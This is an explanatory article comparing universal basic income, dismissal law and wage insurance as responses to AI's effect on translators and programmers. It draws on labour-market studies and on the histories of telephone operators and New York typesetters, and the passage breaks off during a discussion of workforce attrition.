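# Universal basic income and job protection as responses to AI displacement of language and software work

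## What AI has done to translators and programmers, and what the two proposals offer them

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no work requirement and no means test. Job protection is any rule, in law or in a contract, that restricts, delays or raises the cost of removing a worker. Both ideas are far older than today's AI systems, but they have come back into politics because AI now translates documents, writes advertising copy and produces software well enough for many clients and employers to buy less human work or pay less for it.

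Under a UBI, the state pays everyone the same flat amount, which replaces part of the income of people who lose their jobs. Job protection keeps employees in their current jobs at full pay for as long as the rule holds, but offers nothing to people who don't have a job.

Most experiments that newspapers call "basic income" test something narrower called unconditional cash, which has no conditions on work or spending but goes only to selected people, usually for a limited time. These experiments can show whether recipients work fewer hours, but not what happens to wages, prices and taxes when a whole country gets the money.

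Job protection comes in several forms too. Dismissal law, the form that matters most for the comparison below, sets the grounds on which an employer may end a contract and the cost of doing so. Notice laws only require employers to announce mass layoffs in advance. Unions write further limits into collective agreements.

Displacement here means losing a job, commissions or earnings because a machine does the task. The definition is deliberately broad, to include people who keep their work but earn less from it. Suppose an agency used to send a translator 3,000 words a day to translate, and now sends 3,000 words of machine output to correct at half the rate. The translator still has work but earns half as much, and the loss won't appear in unemployment figures.

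### Freelance translators and salaried programmers

Most translators are freelancers with no employees. They sell their work by the word or by the hour to agencies, publishers and companies, often to several in the same week. A client who prefers a machine can simply stop ordering, without having to dismiss anyone. American freelancers also can't easily bargain together over this, because antitrust law treats independent contractors who agree on a price much like a cartel.

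Most programmers earn a salary, and it is usually high. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median yearly wage of software developers at $133,080 in May 2024, not counting the share grants that many technology companies add. The median for interpreters and translators, whom the bureau counts as one occupation, was $59,440. That figure covers only employees, such as hospital and court interpreters and in-house translators. Freelance translators may earn a good deal more or less.

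This difference in status also affects what researchers can measure. Payroll records, layoff announcements and unemployment claims track employees but omit freelancers' lost commissions, so the evidence on translators comes from other sources and is patchier.

### Translation: fewer new jobs, fewer orders, cheaper words

Machine translation was widely used more than a decade before ChatGPT, so translators have the longest record of any occupation under pressure from language software. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) examines what followed the launch of the Google Translate mobile app in 2010. The underlying paper, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, divides the United States into 695 local labour markets and tests whether translator employment did worse where uptake of Google Translate was higher.

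The two economists found a negative relationship between use of a translation app and translators' jobs. But places that use the app heavily may differ from other places in ways that also affect translators, such as having more immigrants or more foreign trade. To account for this, the economists used an instrumental variable, a statistical tool that isolates the differences in app use that come from an outside factor affecting translators' jobs only through app use. The negative relationship remained. They also found that demand for foreign-language skills fell in other occupations and industries.

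The effect is moderate. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight rise in Google Translate use came with a 0.71% drop in translators' job growth, and that there were about 28,000 fewer positions in all. These jobs were never created, so hardly any of them would have shown up as dismissals.

Pay followed a similar path. The Financial Times's *How AI has de-skilled translation* dates the peak in translators' pay, relative to the average for the whole economy, to around 2010, when growth in their numbers also nearly stopped. With the newer AI tools, the number of translators has begun to fall. The matching dates are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the findings from the 695 labour markets.

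For freelancers the better evidence comes from online platforms such as Upwork, where researchers can count individual transactions. Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher takes the change among workers whom a new tool affects and subtracts the change, over the same months, among similar workers whom it doesn't:

effect = (change among translators) − (change among the comparison group)

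*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of Google Translate, which added language pairs at different dates. This allowed a comparison between pairs already added and pairs not yet added, so anything that affected both groups alike, such as a recession, cancels out. Transactions for regular translations fell by 13 to 20%.

*AI and Jobs* (2023) applied the method to ChatGPT, comparing translators with freelancers in construction design. After matching, 2,276 workers remained. The number of jobs translators accepted fell by an estimated 9.0% (a coefficient of −0.094 on the logarithm of jobs accepted), and translation became a smaller share of their work. The study covers one platform and dates from the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the estimate does not show how large the effect is today.

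Lightcast, which sells labour-market data, published contrary evidence at the time. Its *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of job postings for language professionals. But job postings mostly advertise staff positions, so they can easily hold steady while freelance orders shrink.

Translators' own reports are closer to the findings of the platform studies. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, 36% of the translators who answered said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. These figures are nearly three years old, and they are probably too high for the profession as a whole because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about AI.

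Much of the harm to translators comes through lower pay. Agencies increasingly hire them for post-editing, the correction of machine output, at lower rates than for a fresh translation. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes poorly paid post-editing that agencies impose unilaterally through online platforms, where software also handles job allocation and evaluation. It describes a splitting market in which the cheaper end is under threat while technology-related jobs for linguists look fairly healthy. For a freelancer at the cheaper end, displacement looks like a slow pay cut, which layoff counts don't record and dismissal laws don't prevent.

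### Programming: the missing juniors

The most detailed evidence on programmers and other salaried office workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) followed a fixed set of firms month by month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups, or quintiles, by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could take over or speed up, then split each group by age.

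Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% is how far employment in the exposed quintiles fell short of where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Among workers aged 35 to 49, by contrast, employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed quintile and about 6% in the whole sample. The economists say they find no economy-wide job displacement.

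The 19% covers every exposed occupation, including customer service and clerical work, though it is often taken for a figure about programmers. The first version of the study, from August 2025, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. When the economists drop all computer occupations from the newer data, the estimate for young workers hardly changes, which is good evidence that a slump in technology hiring didn't produce the whole pattern. But excluding those occupations can't show how much of the young developers' own loss came from technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic.

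It matters for policy that the gap opened because employers hired fewer people as young as 22 into exposed occupations, not because they dismissed young workers there at a higher rate. Separations (dismissals and resignations together) fell after 2022 in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed.

Anthropic publishes an index of what people ask its Claude models to do. The index separates automation, where a person hands the model a whole task, from complementary use, where the person works along with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put both kinds of use into one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The effect shrank with age. Complementary use was associated with slightly higher employment among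 people over 40. A plausible explanation is that a model replaces what a graduate has learned from books more readily than what an older colleague has picked up on the job.

Base pay changed far less than employment, which is consistent with companies leaving salaries alone but no longer hiring. However, the payroll data omit bonuses and shares, which are a large part of many programmers' earnings.

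The economists call these findings descriptive, with good reason. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate for the most exposed quintile from −18% to −9% and leaves it only marginally significant. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to −8%, which is no longer significant. The data can't show whether education is a rival explanation or part of how AI has its effect. Pandemic schooling, for instance, may have left recent graduates less prepared. But AI may also affect graduates more because a degree is mostly the kind of written knowledge that models have absorbed.

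The pattern is also weaker in national figures. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13.2% in the ADP sample but 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so some of the 19% may reflect large employers rather than the country as a whole. Exposed and unexposed occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT existed, first in one direction and then in the other.

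### The studies that find almost nothing

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The occupations include software developers but not translators. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, whereas the American study uses the type of job as a proxy for the presence of AI.

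Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues who abstained, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use and 4% where it did not, but all of that difference predated ChatGPT. After November 2022 the two groups followed similar trends, and the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. There was no significant effect for developers alone, though estimates for a single occupation are less precise.

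Danish evidence weakens the case that AI is to blame for the decline in junior employment. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations that appears in American payroll data, but it is no steeper at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't. If chatbots were replacing young workers one for one, the decline should be steeper where employers encourage their use.

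Danish law doesn't explain the lack of disruption. Hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, so employers who wanted fewer workers could have cut staff. The two economists give these low costs as one reason for choosing the country.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies the whole American labour market. Its researchers track the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation, because automation at scale would shrink the exposed occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that they found the mix broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. According to Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the mix was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but the change had begun before AI came into wide use at work, and measures of AI exposure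 were unrelated to employment or unemployment. An update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The newest study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), used the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, the months when a new class looks for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

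### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree largely because they measure different workers. The Danish worker-level results cover almost only incumbents, meaning workers already in the occupation, because everyone in the 2024 survey sample held a job in one of the 11 occupations that June. The sample excluded graduates who had looked for a developer's job and failed to find one. The American payroll gap, by contrast, is nearly all among entrants, meaning people trying to get into the occupation.

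The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed workers comes to roughly 1% of employment in the sample. A change that small might not show up at all in a measure of the whole country's occupational mix, so the Yale result and the payroll result can both be right.

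Unemployment is also an imprecise measure here because it misses people who take jobs outside their field. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and goes to work in a shop counts as employed, so the household survey records no harm, even though payroll data show one fewer young developer. Fairlie and Wu's results are good news about joblessness, but they don't settle whether people have lost careers.

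The Danish workplace comparison is harder to discount, though it could have missed an effect of AI for two reasons. If employers everywhere cut junior hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet, then hiring falls at adopters and non-adopters alike and comparing them does not reveal the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would push their estimates toward zero. Their data may also end too early, since they stop at the end of 2024, before coding agents came into general use, whereas the American gap has widened by four points since July 2025 alone. Neither possibility is proven, and until somebody repeats the comparison with data from 2026, the Danish result remains the best reason to doubt that AI accounts for most of the decline.

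Rising interest rates are the most common alternative explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates hurt companies that borrow or raise capital to grow, including many software firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by accounting for how strongly each occupation reacts to rate changes, and the estimate for the most exposed young workers barely changed, from −17.9% to −17.8%. But their measure relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects manufacturing and construction, so it may understate how hard the 2022 increases hit software. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the cause, because the gap kept growing after rates stopped rising and then fell.

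The timing also helps distinguish the end of the pandemic boom from the further decline that followed. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, and their relative position for young workers rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 took the exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal would not explain.

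Remote work is the best-supported alternative to AI as an explanation. Other economists, using online professional profiles and job postings, find that it accounts for much of the apparent AI effect, perhaps because junior workers are harder to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not find this in the payroll data. But Fairlie and Wu, who find no AI effect, find some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in jobs that can be done from home.

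On balance, the evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that employers in exposed occupations have been hiring fewer young people, that AI is probably part of the reason and a growing part, and that experienced programmers as a group have not yet lost out. There are hints that this last point may not hold. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job loss in the state through unemployment insurance claims, and the payroll economists cite work by Hyman and co-authors as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California.

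### The layoffs that employers blame on AI

Newspapers mostly rely on a different number, the monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs, publishes the count and sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gives. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

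Total announced job cuts, by contrast, fell 41% from a year earlier, to 692,510 through November, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Technology companies announced 178,450 of them, 16% more than in 2025, though this includes cuts for every reason and staff of every kind. US unemployment was 4% in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The AI cuts average about 13,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off or discharge well over a million people a month.

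The count of job cuts attributed to AI also varies widely from month to month. It had reached 112,713 by the end of July, when AI accounted for about 24% of all announced cuts. November added 20,992, more than sixteen times October's number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the Challenger report. By subtraction, August, September and October together added fewer than 9,000. A handful of large announcements drives the series, so its swings don't track changes in the technology. Some of those announcements concern cuts planned years ahead. In November, for example, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030.

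Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count records employers' stated reasons, which nobody checks. Some employers have reason to exaggerate AI's role, because a company that hired too many people in 2021 or has falling sales makes a better impression on investors by citing AI than by admitting either problem. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told the same publication that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers en masse.

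Other employers have reason not to mention AI, since blaming it for layoffs invites bad publicity and, in some places, legal trouble. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose in their layoff notices whether AI played a part, and Giella reports that no notice cited it in the following year. Nationwide, employers attributed a fifth of announced cuts to AI. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless employers give investors and state officials different explanations, or the form is so vague that nobody feels obliged to tick the box.

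The larger problem with the Challenger count is that it includes only announced job cuts. It leaves out junior posts that employers don't fill and freelancers who get fewer orders from agencies, the two kinds of displacement for which the evidence is best. The count may well overstate AI's part in the layoffs it lists while understating AI's effect on work in general.

### What $12,000 replaces, and whom a dismissal law covers

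A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult, the amount Andrew Yang proposed in his 2020 presidential campaign, would come to $12,000 a year. That is 9.0% of the median wage for a software developer ($133,080) and 20.2% for a translator ($59,440). If both lost their entire income, the developer would still be $121,080 a year short and the translator $47,440.

Partial losses look different, and for freelancers they are the usual kind. A translator who loses a third of that income is down about $19,800, and the payment makes up 61% of it. A developer who is laid off and takes a job at two-thirds of the old salary is down about $44,400, and gets 27% of it back. A flat payment does more for people who earn less and whose work shrinks without disappearing, and that describes a good many translators. It would hardly cover a programmer's rent in San Francisco. (All of this is before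 whatever taxes pay for the scheme, which would fall more heavily on the developer for as long as the developer has a job.)

A translator also doesn't have to show that a machine took the commission to receive a UBI, whereas enforcing a rule against replacing people with AI requires establishing in each case that AI was the reason. This is some advantage for a UBI, because the poor agreement between the Challenger figures and the New York notices suggests that the reason is hard to establish.

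Dismissal law also divides the two workers, by contract rather than by income. Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act, a typical example, covers employees with more than six months' service in firms with more than ten staff. The employer must justify a dismissal by the employee's conduct, personal capacity or urgent business needs, and when cutting jobs for business reasons must consider age, length of service and family obligations in choosing whom to dismiss. A salaried developer in Munich has this protection. It will not necessarily save the job, because the disappearance of the work can count as a business need, but it makes dismissal slower and often more expensive. In the United States, where employers in every state except Montana can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, the same developer would need a new law to have similar protection.

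A freelance translator has no employment contract, so there is nothing for the act to protect.

| Worker | Yearly pay | $12,000 as a share of it | Would a dismissal law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried developer, past the qualifying period | $133,080 | 9% | Yes |
| Graduate who can't find a first programming job | None from programming | No pay to replace | No |
| In-house translator, past the qualifying period | $59,440 | 20% | Yes |
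| Freelance translator | Varies; $59,440 for comparison | About 20% | No |

The graduate's row is the most troubling one for supporters of job protection. If the payroll evidence is right, AI has so far hurt programmers mainly by reducing the hiring of new ones, and a dismissal law protects people who already have jobs. Such a law might even reduce hiring further. Economists have long expected firing costs to reduce both dismissals and hiring, because employers are more cautious about hires they can't easily undo, and the net effect on total employment is unclear. An employer who suspects that AI will do a junior's work in two years has an extra reason to hesitate if the law makes it costly to let that junior go. Supporters can fairly answer that experienced developers may be affected later, and that it is easier to have the rule in place before then.

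A few countries have tried to extend some of this protection to freelancers. In Spain, self-employed workers who get at least 75% of their income from a single client can be recognised as "economically dependent" and claim compensation if that client ends the arrangement without good cause. A translator who works for one agency might qualify, but not one who spreads the work over five agencies, as freelancers commonly do to be safe.

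## Telephone operators, whose jobs were automated without protection

Almost nothing protected American telephone operators when AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, began replacing them with machines after the First World War. AT&T could generally dismiss them at will, company unions had replaced their independent unions by the early 1920s, and Congress did not create unemployment insurance until 1935. Their case is therefore a good test of how automation affects people already in an occupation and those who would have entered it when no rule protects either group.

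In 1920 most callers could not dial a number. An operator at the local exchange took the request and connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T gave this work almost entirely to young white women, and about 4% of all young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. Turnover ran as high as 40% a year, so roughly one in seven such women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

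Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they reached the right line. The technology dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Switching by hand suited small networks, but in a large city each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing subscriber, and AT&T needed ever more operators to keep up. About a third of its telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T finished the conversion in 1978.

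### Comparing towns that switched at different times

AT&T's regional companies converted exchanges to dial one at a time. In places with fewer than 100,000 people, the change usually took only minutes, on a date announced in the newspapers. Similar towns often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Lowell's experience during those 14 years gives an idea of what would have happened in Lawrence if the operators had stayed. A national before-and-after comparison couldn't show this, because the Depression and the spread of high schools changed young women's work everywhere at the same time.

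*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) applied this comparison to 2,846 towns and smaller cities, 261 of which switched by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changeovers from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and took employment from complete census records for 1910 to 1940. Bigger places tended to switch earlier, so they controlled for population. They also checked that young women's employment had followed similar trends before the changeovers in places that switched and places that didn't.

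Following individual women was harder, because most changed their surnames when they married. The economists used an online genealogy site where family historians had linked many women's census entries from before and after marriage. This let them trace about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later. They matched most of these operators with working women from the same neighbourhood who were similar in age, race and family situation. They then tested whether operators did worse relative to these women in towns that switched than in towns that did not.

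### The operators and the women who came after them

The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80% as soon as a town switched to automatic service. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the usual rate of staying in the job. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all. The drop in employment was largest, about 7 points, for those who had been 26 or older. The estimates for younger women are smaller and less certain.

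Operators who stayed in work after their town adopted dial ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of operators from towns without dial, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These figures are based on what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940, because earlier censuses did not record pay, so they don't capture pay cuts within an occupation. The averages also look mild because many young women of the time left paid work within ten years anyway, but a woman who had planned a career as an operator could lose much more.

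In a 1933 report cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, the US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find openings for the women, who had little other job protection.

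Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of 16-to-25-year-olds in work hardly changed (an estimated rise of 0.03 percentage points), and neither did the shares in school or married. However, at the usual 5% threshold, the data can't rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. In the census, the share of employed young women working as operators dropped by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Teenagers went mostly into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. It barely fell for women in their early twenties, who moved into offices at least as often.

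It is harder to explain why those other jobs were available. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that the young women pushed other groups out of them. Wages didn't visibly fall, though a change of up to 10% would not be detectable in the data. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after automating, so cheaper calls can't have stimulated the local economy. Feigenbaum and Gross favour the explanation that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The title "medical stenographer", for instance, dates from this period.

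This recovery needed a reasonably healthy economy. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch.

### How well the comparison fits software and translation

Automation of the telephone exchanges hurt existing operators and largely spared people entering the workforce. A law restricting dismissals or a payment to experienced operators would therefore have reached the people who needed it most. The pattern seems to have reversed in software, where the early losses are among entrants and employment of experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI has grown.

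Part of the reversal comes from measurement. Feigenbaum and Gross count any job an entrant held, whereas the American payroll study counts only jobs in exposed occupations. By the payroll measure, telephone entrants did terribly, because exchanges nearly stopped hiring them. If any job counts, today's graduates may be doing tolerably, since their unemployment has not jumped. AT&T also kept some experienced operators for long-distance and emergency calls, so the occupation lost its juniors but kept a core of older staff, as programming is doing now. The workforce aged quickly. The share of operators who were young white women born in the United States fell from more than two-thirds in 1920 to little more than a quarter in 1940.

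Experienced programmers' situation still differs from the operators', though. A dial exchange took over an operator's main task in one night, while AI has so far taken over parts of a programmer's job, and senior staff still direct and check the work. If AI takes over that work too, experienced programmers could end up like the older operators, with years invested in a skill that few employers want. Freelance translators are already partly in that position, because AI has reduced the orders and rates of people with established careers.

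Today's entrants may not recover as easily as would-be operators did, for two reasons. Would-be operators had a general schooling that suited office work just as well, whereas computer science graduates have spent years on specialised training. Dial switching also automated one task and did not affect typing, but language models can do much of the clerical and customer-service work that a disappointed programmer might turn to. Young people's employment has fallen behind in those occupations too.

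Feigenbaum and Gross are more hopeful, arguing that most automation today arrives less abruptly than a dial exchange did, so students have time to change their plans. This was reasonable in early 2024, but coding agents have since come into general use in about two years, less time than it takes to finish a degree.

### What losing a job costs in the long run

Censuses before 1940 recorded operators' occupations but not their earnings. Later research on mass layoffs uses administrative records to measure lost earnings. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, studied long-serving employees who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. These workers' long-term earnings losses averaged 25% a year. The losses began before the workers left, and depended more on the local labour market and the worker's old industry than on age or sex.

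Those workers came mostly from manufacturing during a bad decade for the industry, but the figure largely held elsewhere. Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025), in *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, estimated a long-run loss of 22% for people displaced in Ohio between 2002 and 2008, only about 30% of whom had worked in manufacturing.

Most displaced workers find new jobs, but the new jobs pay less. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) found that displaced workers' hourly wages in Washington State dropped at layoff and recovered slowly. Losing a generous employer explained only 17% of the loss. More than half of the fall in wages came from losing a job that had suited the worker unusually well, and retraining can't easily restore that fit.

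Individual losses also vary enormously around these averages. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found very different losses among workers of the same age, sex and education displaced by the same firm. Their column *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (2025), which draws on firm closures in West Germany, attributes much of the large average loss to a minority whose earnings collapsed. Workers who lost little had quickly switched industry, occupation or region.

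As a rough guide, losing 22% of the median American wage for their occupation would cost an in-house translator about $13,100 a year and a software developer about $29,300. A basic income of $12,000 a year would make up 92% of the translator's loss and 41% of the developer's, though it would pay everyone the same amount regardless of how much they lost.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for it as a response to AI. The United States has tried it within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The permanent version began in 2009, and the programme ran until 2022.

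To qualify, a worker had to come from a workplace where the Department of Labor had certified that trade caused the layoffs. The worker also had to be at least 50 on starting the new job, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. If it paid less than the old one, the government made up half the difference:

yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

Payments to a worker could not exceed $10,000 over two years. A worker who had earned $50,000 and found a job at $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year toward the $10,000 gap, bringing income to $45,000. After two years the worker would have received the full $10,000, and income would return to $40,000.

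Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age rule to measure the effect. People laid off just after turning 50 should resemble people laid off slightly younger, except that only the older group could claim straight away. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove this influence, the economists compared certified workers with those whose petitions the department had rejected, who faced the same change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, employment rose by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 among certified workers and fell by 7.7 points among rejected ones. The estimated effect is the difference between these two changes.

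Over the first two years, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect faded to nothing by the fourth year, but by then eligible workers had earned about $18,000 more, not counting the payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who had earned about $69,000. They earned more mainly because they returned to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the new jobs paid less, although critics of wage insurance had feared that it would push people into bad jobs. A likely reason is that job offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so returning quickly offsets the temptation to settle for less.

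The estimate depends heavily on the rejected workers being a fair comparison, since nearly half of the two-year effect comes from their fall in employment. Using certified workers alone gives a smaller but still positive effect.

The programme appears to have saved the government money. Higher income-tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits were worth about $10,800 per eligible worker, while payments and administration cost roughly $3,100. Slightly over half of the saving came from unemployment benefits, which this programme extended well beyond the usual 26 weeks, so a scheme for workers who lose their jobs in ordinary circumstances would save less. Even so, the extra tax alone would have covered the cost.

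Other trials were less encouraging. Canada offered 75% of the pay gap, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and few could. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and take-up stayed low. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the American programme in Virginia, suggested that the programme's long-run results might be no better than those of retraining. The later study has the stronger design, because the Virginia study compared workers in their early fifties with workers in their late forties, and employment after a layoff declines with age anyway. Scale is a more serious worry. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers didn't know which applicants were. If everyone had wage insurance, employers might offer lower wages.

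The American rules would have to change a good deal to suit programmers. A 52-year-old developer whose salary fell by a third from $133,080 would get nothing, because the new salary would be far above the $50,000 ceiling. Without the ceiling, payments of half the lost salary would come to about $22,000 a year and reach the $10,000 limit in under six months. An in-house translator of the same age whose salary fell by a third from $59,440 would reach the limit in about a year.

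Proving the cause of a layoff would also be difficult. Federal investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed considerable discretion to tell layoffs due to trade from layoffs due to automation. A scheme for AI could avoid this problem by insuring against any layoff, but it would cost more. Freelance translators would need a different trigger, such as a fall in declared income. Wage insurance would not help graduates who never got a first programming job, since they have no old salary on which to base a payment.

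## Typesetters and dockworkers, who traded automation for guarantees

Unlike AT&T's telephone operators, who had no say in when dial exchanges arrived, New York's newspaper typesetters and the dockworkers on both American coasts had a say over new machines, because their contracts fixed how employers had to organise the work and they could stop work by striking. In the 1960s and 1970s both groups gave up much of this control in return for employers' promises of a job or an income for existing workers, in some cases for life.

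### New York's typesetters

Until the 1970s most newspaper typesetters worked at a Linotype. They retyped reporters' copy on its keyboard, and the machine cast each line as a strip of type from molten metal. Computerised typesetting, which produced text photographically, was much faster, and nobody needed to retype copy that was already on punched tape or in a computer.

The printers at New York's newspapers belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as Big Six. *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012) recounts how papers without unions, such as the Los Angeles Times, rushed to install computers while the New York papers met fierce resistance. Big Six could even make publishers pay for useless work. When an advertisement arrived already set by an outside shop, union printers had the right to set it again. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*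 (Fleishman, 2019) describes how they then melted the duplicate down. Sherman puts the cost to publishers at $1.2 million a year.

In December 1962 Big Six struck four newspapers, the other publishers locked their workers out, and New York went without its seven daily papers for 114 days. The dispute was over pay, hours and the publishers' wish to set stock-market tables from tape supplied by news agencies. The strike helped put four of the seven papers out of business. In 1965, Fleishman writes, the publishers bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, Big Six demanded half of the savings in wages, and the paper gave up the machine, according to Time's *Unions*.

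The publishers regained that right in July 1974 in exchange for job guarantees. The deal covered 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The figure includes full-time substitutes, who filled in for absent regulars. The contract ran for eleven years, but the job guarantee was for life. Members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41, as Time's *The Press* reported, although it was bound to shrink their union drastically.

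The typesetters had good reason to accept. When Big Six struck the Daily News in May 1974, the paper was still able to print two million copies a day without them, according to a passage by Sherman that History of Information reproduces. Big Six could still trade away its contractual veto, but its threat to strike was losing force, and a few years later the publishers might have offered much less.

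The Times last set an issue on Linotypes on 2 July 1978, when it still had 160 of the machines. The guarantee protected printers' employment but not their craft, so they had to learn other composing-room work, such as pasting up photographic text.

### How attrition empties a workplace

Employers who can't dismiss anyone can still shrink a workforce by attrition, which means not replacing people who retire, resign or die. How long this takes depends on the share who leave each year:

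staff remaining after t years = starting staff × (1 − yearly share leaving)^t

New York's subways and buses are a typical example of how quickly attrition shrinks a workforce. Freeman reports in *Working Class New York* that the city's Transit Authority used attrition to cut its workforce from 42,068 to 34,360 between 1955 and 1960, with the union's tacit approval. At that rate, about 4% a year, a workforce takes 17 years to halve.

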